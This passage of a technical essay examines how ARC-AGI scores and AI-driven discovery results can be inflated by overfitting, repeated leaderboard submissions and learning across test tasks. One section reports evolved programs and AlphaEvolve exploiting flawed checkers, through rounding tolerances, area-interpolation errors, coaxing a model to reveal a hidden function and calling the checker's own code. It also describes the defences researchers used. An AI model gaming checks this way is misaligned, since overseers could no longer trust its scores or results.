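|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Trinh, long reasoning | Programs | 98 | 22 (22%) |
| Nguyen and Trinh, shorter reasoning | Programs | 37 | 10 (27%) |
| Dyachenko | Tasks, using the first program that fit | 9 | 3 (33%) |
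| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Tasks, after up to two attempts | 106 | at least 38 (36%) |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Nguyen and Trinh's model wrote each program once, after working out an answer, with no selection or revision of the programs. An easy task can also add several successes to a count of programs, but only one to a count of tasks. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues required a correct answer for every test input of a task, and 45 of their 120 tasks had more than one test input.

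Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues looked most closely at where the failures come from. They designed 91 grid functions from the training tasks, without looking at the evaluation tasks, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs with them. When the model wrote 16 programs per task, at least one fit the demonstrations on 102 to 106 of the 120 tasks. At least one of the fitting programs also passed the test on only 71 or 72 tasks, and the system submitted a right answer on 61 to 64.

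On 30 or more tasks, the only rules the model had found that fit the examples were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. Another 8 to 11 tasks failed because a wrong rule was chosen over a correct one. In a separate check on evolutionary runs that had hit their search limits, quadrupling the limits did not change the outcome in any of 188 cases.

A program that fails a demonstration is almost certainly wrong. In any one set of 120 tasks, at most two programs produced the right test output without fitting the demonstrations. Discarding programs that fail is therefore safe, and it is also useful. Evolutionary search starting from a single program written by the model solved about 10 more tasks than submitting that program unchanged, with no further model calls and usually within seconds.

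The same model solved 93 of the 120 tasks when it wrote the output grid directly, compared with 68 for the best method that used programs. On 27 of the 28 tasks that only direct answers solved, the model had also written a program that fit every demonstration but failed the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to programs because the direct method used more model calls. The tasks are also public, and a model that was trained on them might recall a grid more easily than it could write a program to produce it. Still, the result suggests that a model can sometimes apply a rule correctly without being able to write it as code.

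None of these failures inflates a score, because fitting the demonstrations alone earns no credit. A solver's designers therefore have good reason to reduce its false positives.

### Choosing the two answers

The simplest protection is to use the second attempt for a different answer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rank programs by fitness, submit the top program's answer to the test input, and then submit the answer of the next-highest program whose answer differs.

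They also tested stopping the search early. With a limit of 16 programs per task, stopping at the first one that fit saved 73% of the budget but lowered the score from 66 tasks to 56. Stopping only after two fitting programs gave different test outputs saved 38% without lowering the score. In the 2 by 2 puzzle, stopping at the first fit would mean submitting only a blank grid, while waiting for a different output would mean submitting the 8s as well.

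Voting can be unreliable after an evolutionary search. It works when incorrect programs make different mistakes and correct ones agree, but Moghe and Chin found that their agents often converged on the same wrong rule, which would win a vote. They merge all programs that produce the same test grid into one candidate, so a common mistake can use only one of the two attempts. Merging discards some information, because agreement among independent runs is evidence that an answer is correct. It makes more sense for programs that share an ancestor, since their agreement is not independent.

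Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found the same difference when they trained a classifier to recognize correct programs. The classifier raised the score by more than four tasks when the model had written the programs independently, but it had no measurable effect on programs from an evolutionary search, because closely related programs are too similar for it to tell apart.

Two different methods are less likely to make the same mistake, so Nguyen and Trinh used the model's direct answer as the first attempt and the output of a program that fit the demonstrations as the second. On the public tasks, this raised the score from 38.47% for the direct answer alone to 48.47%, though some of the gain comes from having a second attempt. In another test with one direct answer per input, they replaced that answer with the program's output whenever the program fit the demonstrations. This corrected nine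 answers and made no correct answer wrong.

A search can also favor simple rules. AlexNot favors programs that compress the task, as CompressARC does with its networks, and a program that stores the demonstration outputs compresses nothing. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language has a built-in command for "the color in the left column" and none for "the color that isn't background," the wrong rule for the 2 by 2 puzzle is the shorter one. The language's designers therefore partly determine which rules the search favors.

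Another option is to leave one demonstration pair out of the fitness score and use it as a final check. That pair is good evidence because no program has been revised to fit it. But this leaves only two pairs to guide the search, and if a program that fails the check is then revised, the search can overfit the third pair too.

### The brute-force objection

An obvious objection to this kind of search is that trying candidates until one fits isn't intelligence. Case and Danger, citing Chollet, note that with unlimited resources, a brute-force search with no intelligence could solve any task. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience but has no term for computation, so by that formula alone, a program that knew almost nothing and tried every possible rule could rate very highly.

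ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost per task alongside each score because ARC Prize considers solving problems efficiently to be part of intelligence. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher with Poetiq's harness than alone, but it also costs much more per task.

The systems described here are also far from literal brute force. Dyachenko's language allows about 10^32 sequences of 20 operations, before counting their parameters, but a full run tries only 1.6 million programs. The same kind of search found nothing when it started at random, so the possibilities are narrowed mostly before the search begins, by the language model and the choice of operations.

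That weakens the charge of brute force but leaves open how much of the answer the model had already learned in training. The cost per task doesn't show this, because it excludes training. A low cost also doesn't mean that a system tried only a few rules. A search can test a great many simple programs for a fraction of a cent, while a single long chain of reasoning from a large model can cost a dollar. Reporting the number of candidates tried alongside the cost would show whether a score came from testing many programs or from long reasoning.

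## When the problem searched is also the problem scored

An evolutionary search on a grid task can overfit because its fitness comes from the demonstration pairs, while its score depends on a hidden output. Researchers also use such searches to look for new mathematical objects and faster programs, often without holding out any test data. They report the same number that the search optimized. Doing this on ARC-AGI would invalidate the score, but it is usually legitimate for a discovery, which is a different kind of claim.

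### Searching for a record

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was an early system of this sort. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four vectors, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

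FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks all the possible vectors. A fixed program then added vectors in that order, skipping any that would break the rule, and the function's fitness was the size of the resulting set. After sampling on the order of a million programs from a language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced the successor, which evolves whole files of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

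For most of these problems, the evolved programs were search routines. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its fitness was the quality of the best object it produced. A routine could therefore score well even if it was useless on any other problem, or on the same problem from a different starting point.

### Training on a single problem

AlphaEvolve's language model keeps the same weights throughout a search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its own attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidate solutions and a checker scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the best solutions more likely, and later attempts start from promising earlier ones. A run costs about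 $500.

Reinforcement learning normally raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore raises log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward of a solution, E is the average over the model's solutions, and β sets how much the top rewards dominate. Suppose one model always earns 0.6, while another earns 1.0 once in ten tries and 0.1 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.19, but with β at 10 the second scores higher on TTT-Discover's objective, about 7.7 against 6.0. An ARC-AGI score is an average over tasks, so the first model would do better there.

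The method lowered the best upper bound on a constant in a 1955 problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380924, set by AlphaEvolve, to 0.380876. It also set records on most of the other problems, but fell just short of AlphaEvolve on one inequality. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a variant that uses less compute by training only a small model, which proposes high-level changes to the current solution.

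TTT-Discover and test-time training on ARC-AGI both adjust a model's weights on the problem at hand. TTT-Discover trains on the score of the model's answer, whereas Akyürek and colleagues trained their model on demonstration pairs, with no feedback on whether its answer to the test input was right.

### Seven days on one GPU kernel

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to a GPU kernel, a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. This kernel computes attention, the central operation in the transformers behind language models. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 replaces the fixed steps of choosing a parent program and requesting a variant. The agent reads earlier versions and hardware manuals, edits the code, runs tests and decides what to try next.

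In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions, each of which gave correct outputs and was at least as fast as the best earlier version. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a highly optimized open-source kernel, and up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library. These gains were measured on eight benchmark settings, covering four sequence lengths, each with and without a mask that hides later words. The search used the same eight settings to calculate fitness.

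### Why a discovery needs no held-out case

Selecting something for its score and then reporting that score is harmless if three conditions hold. They hold for the cap set but not for an ARC-AGI score.

| Premise | The cap set of 512 vectors | A solver's ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim concerns only the thing selected and the cases used to select it | Yes, it concerns these 512 vectors | No, it concerns tasks that neither the solver nor its developers prepared for |
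| A check can cover everything claimed | Yes, a computer can test every group of three | No, the pairs check a rule only in part, and the tasks check a solver only in part |
| The way the result came about makes no difference | Yes, the set is valid however people found it | No, a stored answer and an inferred one score the same |

Checking the cap set means testing about 22 million groups of three vectors, which a computer can do easily. If none of them breaks the rule, the fact that the search went through a million programs is no reason to doubt the result. It would be a reason if the fitness score had covered only a sample of the groups, because the search could then have settled on a set whose violations lay outside the sample.

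Help from people is also harmless. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to place 112 points on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve found such an arrangement in a few days, after the team told it that good solutions probably had near-fourfold symmetry and most of their points near the edge. The arrangement is valid even with this advice, but a comparable hint about a hidden ARC task would invalidate the result, because the solver is supposed to find the pattern itself.

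The last premise explains why even a perfect checker wouldn't make this kind of search acceptable on ARC-AGI. A program that could check its guesses against the hidden output would eventually find the right grid. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the grid, but it wouldn't show that the program could work out rules.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that beating the best known result is good evidence that the model didn't retrieve the solution from its training data. An ARC task, however, always has an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand, so a solver can succeed because the answer leaked.

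### When the search exploits a flaw in the checker

The premise that most often fails in practice is that a check covers everything claimed. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues sought the fewest triangles a network can contain at each density of connections. They had AlphaEvolve propose 100 networks, plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. The true boundary bends so that a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

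The researchers noticed because they knew the optimum. On an open problem, the same score might have looked like a record. They replaced the straight lines with ones that can't pass below the boundary, and the search then converged on the correct solution.

In *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao describes another case from the project, a search for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The checker at first allowed for tiny rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in virtually the same place, so the checker treated their distances as equal. In a third experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could put simple questions to a cheap language model that had access to it. The best programs came to depend on wordings that made the model reveal the function.

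Other searches have produced similar results:

- In *Vulcan* (2025), evolved rules for managing a cache appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%. Part of the gain came from under-reporting how much extra data the rules stored, which the checker didn't verify.
- *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling program that located the checker's own functions while running and tried to use them to compare solutions. The researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015, because genuine ones stopped at about 0.01. Such a filter would also discard a true breakthrough.

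An exploit can also take over the population, like any wrong program that scores well early. To prevent this, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a second agent that inspects the code of each successful candidate and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

Exploiting a checker differs from overfitting and needs a different fix. More networks wouldn't have exposed the triangle error, because the faulty rule would have scored them wrongly too, so the researchers needed a better checker. For the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner, they counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Getting this right takes work, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the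 unstated constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions.

### A kernel tuned on a few input sizes

The AVO result supports the narrow claim that the kernel is faster on the eight settings used in the search. Testing this claim doesn't require new settings, but it does require fresh measurements because timings are noisy. If 500 kernels were equally fast and each timing had a random error of 1%, the kernel with the best timing would look about 3% faster than it is. Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs to reduce this error.

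Yuksekgonul and colleagues encountered the problem with a different kernel. They tested candidates on three machines with the same type of graphics processor, and a different candidate was fastest on each. None beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin.

The broad claim, that the AVO kernel is faster on the inputs people will use, does need to be tested on settings outside the search. Chen and colleagues tested 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and mask. The kernel beat FlashAttention-4 on 74 of them, with an average gain of 3%. The eight original settings are among the 80, so the kernel won on at least 66 of the 72 new ones. The broad claim therefore holds up fairly well, although the 10.5% is a best case, not what a typical user should expect.

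TTT-Discover gives an even clearer example of a kernel that generalized. During training, it timed a kernel for an operation used in protein folding only on H100 processors. On the older A100, the finished kernel took 2,198 microseconds, while the best human entry took 4,531.

Besides staying fast, a kernel has to give correct outputs on inputs nobody tested. The organizers of the competition that supplied the protein-folding problem said TTT-Discover's use of low-precision numbers was within the rules but might cause numerical instability in full workloads.

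### From some values of n to every n

A mathematical search can also lead to a claim about untested cases. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For an n by n grid, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up, which gives 5 for n = 4 and 2,112 for n = 2025.

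Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every n, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found optimal tilings for the perfect squares. One such program was optimal for some other values of n but not all, so it failed as a general method. The original question used n = 2025, which is 45 squared, so the search had found an optimal tiling for it, though it couldn't prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles.

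Testing more values would have exposed this failure, but only a proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with p points along each side. One of its constructions has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this bound is 53 of the 125 points.

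The search had tested its constructions on a large but finite number of primes. Google's Deep Think then derived proofs for constructions of this kind, and in one case Google's AlphaProof put the proof into a form that the Lean proof checker could verify. A checked proof covers the untested primes too, so the construction no longer needs to be tested on held-out primes.

### Whether the search method is any good

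A record shows how good a solution is, but it is only weak evidence about the method that found it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent solutions to the Erdős problem from their model, without evolution or extra training. The best gave a bound of 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve's. So a stronger model with enough attempts can break a record that an elaborate search set earlier.

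Matching a record may show even less. Tao reports that on well-known problems AlphaEvolve often proposed the best solution almost at once, because the problem was in the language model's training data. Its Kakeya construction in four dimensions was essentially one that Bukh and Chao had already published.

To show that a method is good, its developers need to test it on problems they didn't use to design it and report the failures. Georgiev and colleagues reported all 67 of their problems, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted. Comparisons between methods usually use fewer problems. Chen and colleagues found AVO's kernels about 31% faster than those of the strongest competing search, but across only three tasks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. When many teams develop their systems on the same few problems,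 the systems can overfit to them even if every solution is valid.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, ran four search systems on programming-contest problems to test how well scores from a search carry over to private tests. In these contests, a public score guides the search and the private tests decide the ranking. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems on which the researchers scored them. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

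### If every checker is partial

A skeptic could argue that discovery and generalization differ only in degree. The program that checks a cap set may have a bug, a kernel's tests cover only a few of its countless possible inputs, and Lean can verify a proof of a misstated theorem. On this view, three demonstration pairs are just an unusually weak checker.

This is right about kernels. The eight AVO settings are a small sample of all possible inputs, much as three demonstration pairs are a small sample of the cases a rule covers, and in both cases the remedy is to test on something new. So the distinction is between kinds of claim, not between science and puzzles or between search programs, and a single kernel can support both kinds.

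Anyone who distrusts the checker for a cap set can write a second one and run it on the same 512 vectors. The result is a claim about those vectors only, so no others could overturn it. With an ARC solver, the doubt is about tasks it hasn't been tested on, and rechecking its old answers can't remove that doubt.

### Three questions to ask of a result

A reader can sort most reported results by what the search selected, what signal guided the selection, and which new cases the claim covers.

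Yuksekgonul and colleagues searched for a program to remove noise from single-cell data, which are noisy counts of gene activity in individual cells. The search chose the program by its error on one dataset, from the pancreas. A claim about that dataset alone would need no further test, but the researchers claimed more, so they ran the program on two other datasets, where it scored 0.71 and 0.73, against 0.64 for the best existing method. The biologist who reviewed the work said that it would take separate evaluation to show whether data that are cleaner on this measure would lead to new biological findings.

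For an ARC-AGI solver, the questions apply twice. Within a task, the search selects a rule by how well it fits the demonstration pairs, and the claim is that the rule will also work on the test input. Developers also select the solver, often by its scores on public tasks, and claim that it will solve hidden ones.

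## Learning across test tasks and from repeated scores

The 120 trials behind an ARC-AGI-2 score can affect one another. A solver may write a useful program for one test task and reuse it on the next. Developers may also submit a solver, look at its score, and submit a revised version.

These cases differ in whether the hidden outputs influence the solver. A solver that reuses its own programs has learned only from demonstration pairs, which every solver may study. Developers who submit 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score have used information about the hidden outputs, even though they never saw the outputs themselves.

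### Training on past searches

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, an evolutionary search whose language model improves from round to round. In each round, the model writes Python programs for many tasks and revises them. SOAR then fine-tunes the base model on the records of that search and uses the fine-tuned model in the next round.

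Most of the programs in those records are wrong, so training the model to give them as answers would teach it mistakes. SOAR instead pairs a program with a puzzle it does solve and trains the model on that pair. The new puzzle keeps the original inputs, and running the program produces the outputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer to the original task. For example, a program that copies its input fails the 2 by 2 puzzle, but it solves a puzzle with the same inputs in which every output is a copy.

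The loop can therefore continue on test tasks. After several rounds on the public training tasks, SOAR runs more rounds on the test tasks with their outputs hidden. A program it writes for one test task can then change the weights it uses on another.

Pourcel and colleagues report that SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* puts the result above 55% for a group of fine-tuned models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Their answers were combined by a vote that took account of how well each program did on the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues describe SOAR as improving performance "by up to 52%," but 52% is the score, not the improvement.

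This result also reflects the search and the training on public tasks, so it doesn't show how much SOAR gained from carrying lessons between test tasks. To measure that gain, someone would have to compare SOAR with a version that resets its weights before each test task but writes just as many programs.

### A library that grows

Eric Pang's system carries over code instead of weights. It uses Grok 4 to write and revise Python programs, and saves programs in a library that guides its work on later tasks. For example, if it has written a function that finds the one non-background color in a grid, the model can start from that function when a later task involves recoloring a frame to match a lone colored cell.

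In the results Kellogg reproduces, Pang's system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 per task. Grok 4 alone scored 66.7% and 16.0%, and its ARC-AGI-1 run cost $1.01 per task. The system added about 10 points on each benchmark, but it also gave the model more attempts and checked them against the demonstrations. Berman's search, which uses the same model but starts from scratch on every task, scored slightly higher than Pang's system on ARC-AGI-1, at 79.6%.

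The library may have done more to lower the cost, since Berman's search cost $8.42 per task. That comparison is also uncertain, because Berman's rules were in English and needed model calls to run, while Pang's Python programs cost almost nothing to test.

*arc agi*, a copy of Pang's code, includes a saved library of 538 programs from a run on the training tasks. Starting a test with that library is ordinary preparation, much like training a network on public tasks. Information passes from one test task to another only through programs added during the test.

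Neither method guarantees that what carries over is correct. The left-column rule fits all three demonstrations of the 2 by 2 puzzle, so a system could save it in its library as a success and try it again later. The system cannot detect that the rule failed without the hidden output.

### How order and number change the score

Suppose a test contains an easy task and a hard one, and a solver can do the hard one only with a function it writes for the easy one. If the easy task comes first, it solves both. If the hard task comes first, it solves only the easy one, unless it can return to the hard one. The same solver can therefore get different scores depending on the order of the tasks.

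The size of the test matters too. With a pool of 240 tasks made up of 120 such pairs, a test that uses the whole pool always includes a hard task's easy partner, but a test that uses a random half includes it only about half the time. The table shows the solver's chance of getting a given hard task right when that task is in the test.

| Protocol | Random half of the pool | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
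| Reset after each task | 0% | 0% |
| One task at a time in random order, without resetting | about 25% | 50% |
| All tasks at once | about 50% | 100% |

Resetting a solver between tasks shows how well it would do on a single new task. The score doesn't depend on the order of the tasks, and its expected value doesn't depend on how many there are. The usual formula for the margin of error also applies. If the solver keeps what it learns, the formula can give too small a margin, because one lucky addition to its library may help it solve several tasks.

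When a solver gets all the tasks at once, its score measures how well it handles that particular batch. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports such a score for a model trained jointly on public puzzles with the test outputs hidden. The batch can matter a lot. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% after training on all the tasks together, but only 19.6% when Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained it from scratch on one task at a time. Both scores are valid, but only the 19.6% estimates how the model would do on one puzzle with no others to learn from.

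In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a sequential approach he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential." A forecaster predicts the next case, then learns the outcome and uses it to predict the one after. Because the forecaster predicts each case before learning from it, the approach needs no reset or separate test set.

On ARC-AGI, the solver would submit its two answers to a task before learning anything from that task that it could use on later ones. The scorer could then reveal the correct output, as in Dawid's version, because the solver could no longer change its answers. This would show whether the solver improves with practice. Chollet's formula counts that practice as experience, so a correct answer on the last task would indicate less intelligence than a correct answer on the first.

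But one pass through 120 tasks is too short to show much. If a solver got 20% of the first 40 right and 30% of the last 40, the 10-point rise would be about as large as its standard error. An evaluator would need to repeat the test in many random orders, restarting the solver each time.

### What Kaggle allows

On Kaggle, a single run covers the 120 semi-private and 120 private grid tasks together, as Nguyen and Trinh describe. An entrant can choose to treat the tasks separately, work through them in sequence, or train on the whole batch.

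A system that learns across the batch could therefore use semi-private tasks to help with private ones. This gives the system twice as many tasks to learn from as either set alone would, without revealing any answers. If ARC Prize later ran it on just the semi-private tasks, its score could fall even though nothing had leaked and the tasks were no harder.

A commercial model with fixed weights effectively resets after each grid task, as long as nothing from one task stays in the prompt for the next.

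### Memory between levels and between games

In ARC-AGI-3, later levels build on earlier ones, so the test would not work as intended if an agent's memory were wiped after each level. The official prompt, which *ARC-AGI-3* reproduces, tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize says its current standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

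Whether an agent makes any progress can depend on how much it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI's software retained its reasoning and compacted the history.

Kaggle entrants choose how their systems handle memory. The leading entry in June 2026 kept its instructions and recent history but discarded the oldest messages, according to ARC Prize. The second-place entry updated a written reflection roughly every ten steps. It also kept a list of object types that did nothing when clicked, but used it only for the current level, presumably because the same object might matter in the next one.

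A model's weights can change during a test without the model learning from the test. One ARC-AGI-3 entry by Frieder swapped in a new set of weights after six hours. Frieder had trained those weights beforehand by reinforcement learning and did not train any weights on the test games.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives no rule about memory between games. The people in its human baseline played about nine games per session and remembered the earlier ones. An agent that starts each game with no memory of earlier games therefore has less practice with the format than many of them, while an agent that kept notes across all 55 games in a hidden set would have more.

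Remembering the *same* game from an earlier attempt is different, because the score then depends on which attempts count. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level, and an agent explores for 200 actions, restarts, and finishes in 10. If only the final attempt counts, the agent gets the maximum of 115%. If all 210 actions count, it gets (20/210)², or about 0.9%. If the human median was also 20, an official run would have stopped the agent at 100 actions, and it would have scored zero.

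*Kepler* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, acknowledges that the agent's scores came from learning first and replaying later, and aren't comparable with official scores. When the developers restricted how the agent could reset attempts, its score on one game fell from 82.16 to 14.29. A bug that could freeze the agent may have contributed, but the drop is large enough that scores need to be reported with the rules on memory.

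### The best of 20 equal solvers

Feedback from the scorer can raise a score without making the solver any better. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a solver, and each would solve 24% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a test of 120 tasks, the standard error of one version's score is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 120) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

Most versions will score between 20% and 28%. But the highest of 20 independent results from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version should score about 24 + 1.87 × 3.9 ≈ 31%. If the team reports only that version, it appears to have gained seven points, but the gain is due to chance, and the version's expected score on a fresh set of tasks is still 24%.

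More versions would raise the best score further, but slowly, to about 34% with 100 versions and 37% with 1,000. More tasks would lower it, and on a test of 1,200 tasks the expected score for the best of 20 versions would be only about 26%.

This is close to a worst case, because it treats the 20 results as independent. Versions of one solver tend to succeed on the same tasks. Nguyen and Trinh's four runs of a released NVARC model all scored between 28.5% and 29.9%, a much narrower spread than a standard error of 3.9 points would produce. If that spread is typical, picking the best of 20 reruns would add only a point or so. For versions that use different methods, the gain would fall between these two estimates.

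The narrow spread doesn't mean that each score is accurate to within a point. All four runs used the same semi-private tasks, and if those tasks happened to suit the model, all four scores would be too high together. Repeating the run reduces one kind of noise but does nothing about the choice of tasks. (Kaggle also gives partial credit on tasks with several test inputs, which makes the standard error slightly smaller than the formula suggests.)

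### Learning from a leaderboard

The calculation also assumes that the team wrote all 20 versions before seeing any scores. Usually, a team makes a change, submits it, and builds on it if the score goes up. This can gradually fit the solver to that particular test set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

In their 2015 paper on leaderboards, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed how this can happen even when nobody understands the test. On a test with 120 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, keep those that score above 50%, and answer each question by a majority vote among them. Each set they keep is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote combines those small advantages. It would get about 70% of the questions right, but the person would still be guessing on any new question.

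This exact trick wouldn't work on ARC-AGI, because random grids are almost never correct and entrants on Kaggle don't see the hidden tasks. But keeping changes that happened to raise the score works in a similar way. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which uses ARC as an example, describes repeated score reports on a fixed test as a slow information leak.

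Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team its new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the scores it does show. With a margin of four points, a team at 24% that scored 26%, 23% and 27% would see 24% each time, while a score of 29% would appear as 28%. The team can no longer tell whether a small change helped, so it can't accumulate small gains that come from luck.

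On a test as small as ARC-AGI's, the margin is hard to choose. A four-point margin wouldn't hide the 31% in the best-of-20 example, and one above seven points would also hide many real improvements. The Ladder's theoretical guarantee doesn't help much, because its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases. With 120 cases, 1 divided by that cube root is about 0.2, or 20 points, before including the bound's other factors.

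In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, the reusable holdout, which compares a measurement on data the developers can see with the same measurement on hidden data. If the two results agree within a slightly randomized margin, the developers get back only the visible result. Otherwise, they get the hidden result with random noise added. After a limited number of disagreements, the hidden data must be replaced.

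For example, a team whose solver scores 26% on public tasks and 24% on hidden ones would receive a score of 26% and learn almost nothing specific to the hidden set. A team whose solver scores 42% on public tasks and 25% on hidden ones would receive a score of about 27% and learn that its solver has overfitted. This works only if the public and hidden data come from the same source. That is roughly true of the evaluation sets in ARC-AGI-2 but not of the games in ARC-AGI-3, because the designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones.

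### How ARC Prize reused its private tasks

The original private set was exposed to adaptive overfitting for years. In its announcement of the 2024 competition results, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that the set had only 100 tasks, had not changed since 2019, and carried some risk of overfitting after roughly 10,000 submissions. That count was loose, since the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries.

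The set's small size also made the rankings uncertain. The second to fifth prizes in 2024 went to teams with scores of 40%, 40%, 37% and 37%, each with a standard error of about five points. ARC Prize couldn't measure the overfitting by comparing its sets, because it suspected that people would find some sets harder than others.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and the private tasks to choose the winners, which separated feedback from the final ranking. The 2026 rules also required participants to publish their solutions before they received official private scores, so they couldn't use those scores to choose what to submit.

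| Competition | Teams | Entries | Average entries per team | Live leaderboard | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 12 | 100 private tasks | The same 100 tasks |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 10 | Semi-private tasks | Private tasks |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 and 3 together | 8,466 | 98,208 | 12 | For ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | Private sets |

The 2026 figures come from Faisal. The number of entries rose more than sixfold in a year, mostly because more teams entered. The average number of entries per team, which matters more for a single team's choice among its own versions, barely changed. Leading teams may have submitted far more often than average.

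Teams also have a practical reason to rely on the leaderboard, especially for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that the developer of June's third-place entry found that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score. Banwait's agent averaged 72.5 on the public games but scored 16.53 on the hidden ones. The two scores are calculated differently, so the gap doesn't directly measure overfitting. Still, developers who can't rely on results from the public games will be tempted to use leaderboard scores to decide which changes to keep. Banwait plots the hidden scores of successive submissions by the change each one introduced.

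### Public and private leaderboard scores

The new arrangement allows a check for adaptive overfitting by comparing an entry's live leaderboard score with its private score. Chollet and colleagues list only private scores for the 2025 winners, but an indirect comparison is possible for NVARC. It won with 24.03% on the private tasks, while Nguyen and Trinh's runs of the released model scored about 29% on the semi-private tasks.

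That five-point gap is in the direction adaptive overfitting would produce, but it is slightly less than one standard error for the difference between two independent sets of 120 tasks. Nguyen and Trinh also may not have used exactly the same settings as the winning entry. So the gap is weak evidence that the team had overfitted to the leaderboard.

The 2026 results don't settle the matter either, because they only let us compare one team's public score with the winner's private score. On ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's best entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, and the winning private score was 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, the scores were 75.56% and 72.56%. A proper check needs both scores for the same entry, preferably for many entries, because any one of them could have been lucky.

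Luck can raise the winning score even on a private set that nobody has used for feedback, because the winner is whoever scored highest on it. Suppose the four teams that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 were equally good, and each would solve 88% of similar tasks in the long run. If their results were independent, we would expect the best of the four to score about 91%, close to what Chen's winning system got. Its score might therefore fall by a few points on a new set of tasks, even without any leak or overfitting. This much luck could easily change the order of the top teams, but it can't explain the rise from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, which is about 17 times the standard error of the earlier score.

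## Preparing a model for the task family before the test

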